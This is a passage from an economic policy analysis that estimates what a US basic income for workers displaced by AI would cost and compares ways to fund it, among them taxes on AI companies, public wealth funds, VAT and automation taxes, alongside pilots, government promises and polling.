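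A basic income does well on the first two of these tests, since it reaches everybody and still works if jobs disappear. It does worse on feasibility, because extending unemployment insurance needs no new system and far less money. The hardest test is agency. Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, and a basic income gives them less control than the other main government schemes. Citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms, but a basic income gives them no capital of their own. Some critics fear that governments would stop paying once people's work had no value and strikes no longer hurt anybody.

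Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic, because every rich country already makes large transfers to old and disabled people whose labour earns little. Recipients could also buy shares with the cash if they wanted control. However, people may save too little or invest badly, and concentrated ownership can harm people who own nothing. Three years of payments in Texas and Illinois added almost nothing to recipients' wealth, which supports the worry about saving.

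*Economic Policy for AGI* covers 24 measures and scenarios ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without labour. It makes a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, the core of a "least regret" strategy, meaning one that would not look like a bad mistake in any of the scenarios. The ranking of measures comes from an automated evaluation, so it is closer to structured opinion than to evidence.

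The example of the worker on $40,000 shows why a negative income tax suits this aim. The table gives what each scheme would pay in a year, with Ontario's formula for the negative income tax and no extra taxes to fund any of them:

| What happens to the worker | Unemployment insurance | Wage insurance | Negative income tax | UBI of $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the job and the salary | $0 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
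| Keeps the job, but pay falls to $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,489 | $12,000 |
| Is out of work for six months, then earns the old salary again | $10,000 | $0 | $6,989 | $12,000 |
| Has been out of work for over a year | $0 | $0 | $16,989 | $12,000 |

The negative income tax and the UBI both pay something in every bad case, but the negative income tax pays nothing when the worker is unaffected. Once taxes are counted, the two schemes differ less than they appear to in the table. The negative income tax still depends on an office learning quickly that someone's pay has fallen.

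A phased strategy needs a signal that the next phase has begun. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the unemployment rate. At 10%, it would supplement unemployment insurance with support for the hardest-hit industries and relief for basic needs. Anthropic says it is less sure what to do beyond that. But the unemployment rate can mislead. It fell in the year to November 2026 although employment hardly grew, and it does not measure pay cuts. Dynan and colleagues prefer policies that work in several scenarios, which would make the timing less critical.

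## Paying for a national basic income

Paying a basic income of $1,000 a month to every adult in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) counts 341.8 million residents in July 2025, of whom 72.0 million were under 18. Paying the other 269.8 million people $12,000 each comes to $3.24 trillion.

Federal revenue was a record $5.40 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The government spent $7.40 trillion that year and borrowed the difference. The basic income payments would equal 60% of that revenue. If the government borrowed their whole cost as well, the deficit would be about $5.2 trillion, or roughly a sixth of the country's output, compared with 14.7% in 2020, the first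 year of the pandemic.

The payments would also cost about as much as Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid combined, which came to $3.23 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Leaving out people aged 65 and over, most of whom have a pension that automation cannot take away, would save $775 billion, but the payment would no longer be universal.

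*Debatable*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, and treats that as a reason not to discuss the idea further. The estimate is too high for paying only adults and too low for paying all residents, which would cost $4.1 trillion, but it is the right order of magnitude.

### What taxpayers would pay on balance

These are gross costs. Most people who received the payment would also pay some of the tax that funded it, so much less money would really change hands. Suppose everyone gets a payment B and pays a flat tax t on all other income Y:

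net gain = B − tY

A person breaks even when the tax equals the payment, at an income of B/t. With $12,000 and a 25% tax, that is $48,000. Five adults might come out like this:

| Other income | Payment | Tax at 25% | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | +$7,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 |
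| $100,000 | $12,000 | $25,000 | −$13,000 |

The government pays out $60,000 and collects $60,000. Three people gain a total of $21,000, and the other two lose the same amount. The net cost is therefore $21,000, about a third of the gross cost. The break-even income equals the average income of the five people, $48,000, as it does whenever a flat tax raises exactly what the payments cost.

Milton Friedman used the same rule. The World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) quotes his example, in which a person who receives 1,000 and pays a 20% tax breaks even at an income of 5,000.

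In *The Cost of Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, a political philosopher who supports basic income, estimated the cost of paying $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child nationwide, with a 50% tax rate. He put the gross cost at $3.415 trillion and the net cost at $539 billion, or about 3% of output at the time. The average family that gained had two members and earned about $27,000.

The net cost is so low partly because the tax rate is high. At 50%, a single adult breaks even at $24,000 instead of $48,000, which means far fewer people gain. A worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $25,000 because of AI would gain nothing overall, whereas at 25% they would be $5,750 ahead. High rates on low earnings also discourage work, which is probably one reason why couples in the experiments of the 1970s cut their hours so much.

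The gross cost overstates the burden on taxpayers, and the net cost doesn't show the tax rates they would face. A new 25% tax would have to apply to about $13 trillion of income, or 43% of output, to cover the payments. Americans probably have that much taxable income, but they would owe the new tax on top of existing ones. A single worker earning $40,000 already pays 12% in income tax and 7.65% in payroll tax on an extra dollar, and would keep about 55 cents of it after the new tax. If people responded by earning or reporting 10% less, the new tax's rate would have to rise to nearly 28%, and existing taxes would bring in less too.

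The tax makes a basic income work better as insurance. At the 25% rate, a worker earning $40,000 is $2,000 ahead while employed and $12,000 ahead after a layoff, because they no longer owe tax on the wage.

Supporters often subtract the cost of the programmes that a basic income would replace. The World Economic Forum article puts the possible saving at hundreds of billions of dollars. Refundable tax credits, which a basic income could replace, cost $225 billion in fiscal 2025. But people on low incomes receive much of this money now, so they would gain less than the full $12,000.

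### What happens to the tax base if wages shrink

Most of the revenue that a government would use to replace lost wages comes from taxes on work. In fiscal 2025, individual income tax raised $2.66 trillion and payroll tax $1.75 trillion, together 84% of federal receipts. Wages are the largest part of the income tax base. Corporate income tax raised $452 billion, or 9%.

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. If total output did not change, wages would fall by a quarter, and so would payroll tax revenue, a loss to the government of about $440 billion a year. If two-thirds of income tax comes from wages, it would lose about another $440 billion in income tax. The total loss of $880 billion is more than a quarter of the cost of the basic income, and it would come when more people needed the money.

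Owners of capital would receive the $4.5 trillion a year that workers lost. A tax of about 20% on that money would replace the lost tax revenue, before funding any basic income. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, but companies pay it only on profits after deductions. A 2025 law let them deduct more of certain investments immediately, and corporate tax receipts fell by 15% that year. Delayed payments explain nearly half of the fall. A company that spends heavily on data centres can therefore report large revenues and pay little tax for years.

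If output grew by a third at the same time, wages and the taxes on them would hold steady, but all the growth would go to owners of capital. The government would then need a way to tax those owners, and most proposals from AI companies and their critics are attempts to find one.

### Taxes on AI companies and their investors

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a large part of the labour force will probably need long-term income support. He suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. As in Anthropic's framework, he would turn to a basic income only if other measures, including tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, were not enough.

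The usual objection to such taxes is that they discourage investment and slow growth. Amodei thinks AI may weaken this objection, because if machines do most thinking work and help to build better machines, growth could be fast and hard to stop, and sharing the gains would be the harder problem. That is possible, but this growth would also depend on enormous spending on chips and power stations, which investors fund because they expect a return. A high tax would do least harm if it fell on profits well above what investors need to fund the project.

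Amodei gave no rates in the essay. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he had suggested a "token tax" of 3% of the revenue from using a model, which AI companies, including Anthropic, would pay, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025). If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year, that would raise $30 billion, or $111 per adult.

A tax on AI companies would also miss much of the gain from AI. If an insurer pays $20,000 for software to do a job that used to cost $50,000 in wages, the AI company receives the $20,000, while the other $30,000 goes to the insurer's shareholders or, if insurers compete hard, to customers through lower premiums. Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies are "relevant", since almost every large company now uses AI and many build some of it.

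Another problem is that the companies to be taxed may be in a different country from the workers who lose their jobs. Mureithi notes that Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines have large workforces in customer service and data processing. Their governments have little power to tax the American companies whose software replaces those workers, and an American tax would presumably pay for a basic income for Americans. In Wossnig's simulation, Britain and the European Union face a milder form of the same problem.

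A capital gains tax applies to the rise in value of any share, so it does not require a definition of an AI company. But investors pay only when they sell, and when a higher rate is coming they can sell early or hold on for longer. Under current American law, their heirs can escape tax on the gain altogether. Retirement accounts, charities and foreigners together own most American shares and pay little or no US capital gains tax.

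Alongside the essay, Anthropic promised $200 million for its work on job displacement, though Fortune (2026) found few details about how the company would use the money. If all of it were paid out as cash, about 16,700 people would get $12,000 each for one year.

### A public stake in AI

Altman's support has shifted from cash payments towards ownership. According to Knight, he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he favoured a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. Unlike a fixed cash payment, a shareholder's wealth grows as AI companies become more valuable.

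Altman had worked out one version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of private land. He put American companies at $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, expected both to double in ten years, and took off 15% because the tax would lower their value:

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 0.025 = $3.4 trillion a year

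Divided among 250 million adults, that is about $13,600 each, close to Altman's $13,500. More than a third of the money comes from land, which has nothing to do with AI but cannot be moved abroad. After ten years, a company's original shareholders would have about 78% of it left. Investors would take this into account, and new companies might list elsewhere.

A fund that kept its shares and paid out only the returns, at 4% a year, would need $81 trillion of assets to provide $3.24 trillion a year. That is more than the combined value of all companies on American stock exchanges at the end of 2025. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary whom Knight quotes, mentions a fund that would own half of all AI shares. If AI companies were worth $10 trillion, this fund would pay out $200 billion a year at 4%, or $741 per adult, about half of the average yearly dividend in Alaska.

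The timing of a fund's returns suits a basic income better than the fund's size does. If AI replaces many workers, AI shares should be worth a lot, and if it replaces few, the dividend will be small but fewer people will need it. However, share prices can collapse while layoffs continue, and a fund takes decades to build unless the government borrows to buy shares or takes them from companies. A government that owned half of the AI industry would also lose money whenever it enforced a safety rule that lowered profits.

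In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) argues for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help to build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it, partly as an answer to hostility towards data centres. For a country whose AI comes mostly from foreign companies, buying part of the infrastructure may be more realistic than taxing profits that are never reported to its tax office. Taxpayers would then also bear the loss if the data centres turned out to be a bad investment.

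Amodei mentions "universal capital accounts", which would give each person their own investments instead of a share in a common fund. The United States has begun something similar on a small scale, with $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18, or just over two months of a basic income. Individual accounts are harder for politicians to take money from than a common fund, but an owner who sells the shares after a layoff gets no income from them later.

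Universal basic compute would give each citizen an amount of computing power to use, sell or give away. A freelance programmer might use it to run AI agents. Most laid-off claims managers would have to sell theirs to pay the rent, so they would in effect receive a cash payment of uncertain size, and the price of computing power would probably fall as chips improved.

### Universal high income

Elon Musk goes further than Altman or Amodei. Mureithi reports that Musk wants the government to fund a "universal high income" in response to mass unemployment. Musk expects AI and robots to make work optional within 10 to 20 years, and has said there will be no poverty and therefore no need to save.

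Musk has not said how high the income would be. Paying every adult $60,000 a year would cost $16 trillion annually, more than half of the country's current output. His case therefore depends on output growing several times over. If it did, a government could hand out a great deal of money without raising the prices of goods that robots make cheaply, though rents could still rise where land is scarce.

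Even with that much output, somebody would own the robots, and the government would still have to tax them, take a share of them or create money to buy what they made. The advice about saving is the most dangerous part for an ordinary household, because saving money that turns out not to be needed does little harm, while people who stop saving and then lose their jobs may have nothing to live on.

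### Taxing spending or automation

Andrew Yang planned to fund much of his $1,000 a month with a 10% value-added tax (VAT), a tax on spending that nearly every rich country except the United States has. Each business charges the tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid to its suppliers. Suppose a software company sells an insurer a claims system for $100 and collects $10. The insurer charges $400 for its policies, collects $40 and subtracts the $10 it has already paid. The government receives $40 in all, which is 10% of the final price. (Most countries exempt insurance, but the method is the same for a shop or a factory.)

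Two features of this tax suit an economy with less work. A business can't deduct wages, so it owes the same amount whether people or machines did the job. The tax also applies where the customer lives, so Britain can collect it on an AI subscription sold from California even if the profits never reach Britain.

The main drawback of a VAT is that poorer people pay a larger share of their income, because they spend nearly all of it. The basic income would more than make up for this. Somebody with only the $12,000 payment who spent half of it on taxed goods would pay $600 in VAT. Rich people who save much of their income would pay little until they spent it, so the tax would be slow to reach the gains of AI investors. It would also raise prices when it began, which would hurt retired people living on savings unless they got the payment too.

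A tax on automation directly targets the cause of the job losses. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on each automated job makes firms take account of the spending lost when they lay off workers. Mureithi describes a looser "automation dividend", which would tax part of the productivity gains from AI to fund an income floor for affected workers.

Automation is hard to measure, and therefore hard to tax. An insurer that replaces 100 claims handlers with AI has automated 100 jobs, but a new insurer that never hires any has automated just as much without any layoffs to count. If only the first insurer paid the tax, established companies would lose business to new ones, and their workers would lose their jobs anyway. The revenue is also unreliable, because the more automation the tax prevents, the less it raises.

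Reducing the tax on work might achieve some of the same aim with less paperwork. An employer who replaces a worker earning $40,000 with software eliminates $6,120 in payroll tax. If a VAT replaced part of the payroll tax, firms would have less reason to automate jobs that software does no better than people. But the VAT revenue used to replace the payroll tax could not also pay for a basic income.

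### How far each source would go

The table shows roughly what each source could pay, divided equally among 269.8 million adults. The first column contains assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and the results ignore any change in behaviour.

| Source | Raises per year | Monthly payment per adult | What $1,000 a month would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of AI revenue, if revenue is $1 trillion | $30 billion | $9 | AI revenue over three times US output |
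| Capital gains tax up 10 points, on $1 trillion of gains | $100 billion | $31 | Over three times all the gains |
| $18,000 for each of 8 million automated jobs | $144 billion | $44 | 180 million automated jobs, more than exist |
| Half of AI companies, worth $10 trillion, paying 4% | $200 billion | $62 | AI companies worth $162 trillion |
| Corporate tax up 10 points | $215 billion | $66 | An extra tax of 150% of profits |
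| 10% VAT on $10 trillion of spending | $1 trillion | $309 | A VAT of 32% |

At these sizes, none of the sources closely tied to AI would pay for anything near $1,000 a month. Together, without the VAT, they would pay a little over $200, and less once overlap is counted, because a company that pays one tax has less profit left for another to tax. AI would have to account for a much larger part of the economy before its profits could support everybody. Until then, a large basic income would depend on ordinary taxes that most working people pay. The proposals from AI companies' leaders therefore suit a later stage than the job losses those leaders warn about.

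A smaller payment is feasible. The VAT in the table would fund about $300 a month for every adult, and anyone who spent less than about $74,000 a year would receive more than they paid in the tax. The government could also borrow to fund payments for a year or two in an emergency, as it did in 2020. But the national debt has passed $40 trillion and cost $1.36 trillion to service in fiscal 2026, and in Wossnig's simulation, debt grew explosively when borrowing funded a permanent payment.

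### What governments have promised

Taiwan has come closest to paying an AI dividend, because it makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on. Santens (2026), in *ITSA Newsletter*, reports that the president's proposed budget for 2027 includes NT$10,000 (about $314) for every person. The NT$235.7 billion total would come from higher tax revenue, mostly because of the chipmaker TSMC. The president acknowledged that people in services and traditional industries had not felt the boom equally. Taiwan made similar payments in 2023 and 2025, so it is mainly the reason given for this one that is new. A single payment of $314 is a bonus from a good year rather than a basic income, and Taiwan's economy is forecast to grow 11% in 2026.

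President Trump has promised larger sums with less funding. In November 2025 he said that $2,000 cheques, paid for by tariffs, would go out in mid-2026. Axios' *Trump's $2,000 tariff checks would cost $450 billion, analysis finds* (2025) reports the Yale Budget Lab's estimate and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that Congress would have to pass a law first. The Supreme Court then struck down many of the tariffs, the government refunded $145 billion, and net tariff income for the fiscal year was about $173 billion. Total federal spending rose by $386 billion that year, less than the cheques would have cost, so the government can't have sent them by the end of September.

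In September 2026 Trump promised a $5,000 "dividend" to every adult citizen if the Republicans kept control of Congress in the November elections. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, calculated in *$5,000 Dividends Would Cost $1.2 Trillion* that the payments would cost more than all three rounds of pandemic cheques combined. They would raise the projected deficit for 2027 to $3.1 trillion. The one-time payment equals five months of a basic income of $1,000 a month and would provide no income to somebody laid off a year later.

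Trump has also talked about AI itself as a source of money. In June, according to Fortune, he spoke of "giving back something to the public" and predicted that it would be very popular. James Talarico, the 2026 Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, campaigned for an AI dividend that would give every citizen a piece of the AI companies. He described the payments as royalties for the human work that AI companies had used. Unlike insurance against job loss, royalties would be due even if nobody lost a job.

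Bonnie Watson Coleman, a Democrat from New Jersey, has made a more careful proposal in Congress. Her bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would create a three-year federal trial with 20,000 people. Half of them would receive a monthly payment equal to the fair market rent for a two-bedroom home in their area. With 10,000 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a change in employment of about 2 percentage points, far smaller than any American trial so far could detect. If the rent averaged $1,500 a month, the payments would cost $540 million over three years, more than all 122 recent American pilots combined paid out. Neither version of the bill has become law, and the trial would not be specifically for people who had lost work.

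In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country might need some sort of basic income, along with retraining, to support workers in industries that AI wipes out, though this was not government policy. Mureithi reports that Friedrich Merz and Karsten Wildberger in Germany are also open to the idea, which is more surprising because Merz had been cautious about it. None of the three has specified an amount, a date or a tax.

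### Why most pilots ended

Most American pilots ended because their funding ran out. The American Rescue Plan of 2021 gave state and local governments $350 billion to recover from the pandemic, and many cities used some of it for guaranteed income. They had to commit the money by the end of 2024 and must spend it by the end of 2026. Charities paid for many of the other pilots and usually agreed to fund a study rather than a permanent service.

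Cities and counties are also badly placed to take over. Nearly all of them have to balance their budgets each year, so a wave of layoffs would reduce their tax revenue just as more people needed the payments. The federal government can borrow during a recession, which is a strong reason to fund protection against job loss nationally.

Legislators in Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have also barred local governments from running the programmes, mostly on the grounds that unconditional cash discourages work. In Texas, Harris County, which includes Houston, planned to use pandemic relief money to pay about 1,900 households $500 a month for 18 months. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued, arguing that the Texas constitution forbids gifts of public money. The Texas Supreme Court blocked the payments in 2024 before they began.

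Cook County, which includes Chicago, has instead funded a permanent programme to follow its pilot. The pilot used federal pandemic money to pay 3,250 households $500 a month for two years. In November 2025 the county board put $7.5 million of its own money into the 2026 budget for the permanent programme, enough to pay at most 1,250 households at the same rate. About 233,000 people had applied for the pilot, and paying all of them would cost $1.4 billion a year. A programme of this size can help some poor families, but it is too small to guarantee payments to people who lose their jobs in future.

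Ireland's scheme for artists is the clearest case of a trial that led to a lasting national programme. From 2022 the government paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other arts workers, chosen at random from eligible applicants, and followed a control group of 1,000. A cost-benefit analysis for the government found that each euro of public money produced €1.39 in benefits to society. Most of this was the value the analysts put on better well-being, so the scheme did not pay for itself in tax. The government then continued the support through a successor scheme, which also covers 2,000 artists for three years at a time.

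The Irish programme survived partly because it is small and has a definite purpose. Its payments cost about €34 million a year, and supporters can defend it as arts funding even to people who dislike basic income. Artists also have irregular earnings, much like the freelancers who have lost work to AI. Scotland has also announced a £30 million pilot for up to 2,000 artists, according to Santens's September *ITSA Newsletter* (2026), and South Korea is working on a similar scheme. Although the Irish programme is permanent, each artist's payments still end on a set date.

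### What voters think

Public support for basic income depends on what people are asked. When Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans in 2017 about a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 48% were in favour. Among those supporters, 80% thought the companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes for it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2020 about a federal payment of $1,000 a month to all adults, whether or not they work, 45% were in favour and 54% against. Two-thirds of adults under 30 supported it, while nearly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over were opposed.

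Both polls predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether recent layoffs have changed people's minds. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey closer to the present debate, in which more people preferred a guaranteed public job to a universal payment.

Basic income has done worse in actual votes than in polls. In November 2024, more than three-quarters of Oregon voters rejected a 3% tax on large companies' sales above $25 million that would have given every resident about $1,600 a year. Opponents in both parties had argued that companies would raise prices and that the state would lose money for its services. The measure was close to what AI company leaders and many supporters propose, a universal payment funded by big business. In October 2025, about 63% of Hamburg voters rejected a three-year trial for 2,000 residents, which would have cost the average taxpayer very little.

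These votes took place before many people had reason to fear for their jobs, and a severe slump could change opinion quickly, as the pandemic did for emergency cheques. The votes still suggest that people do not support a payment merely because somebody else appears to be funding it. Santens reports that in 2026 a developer offered $10,000 to every household in a Pennsylvania township where it wanted to build a data centre, and the residents turned it down.
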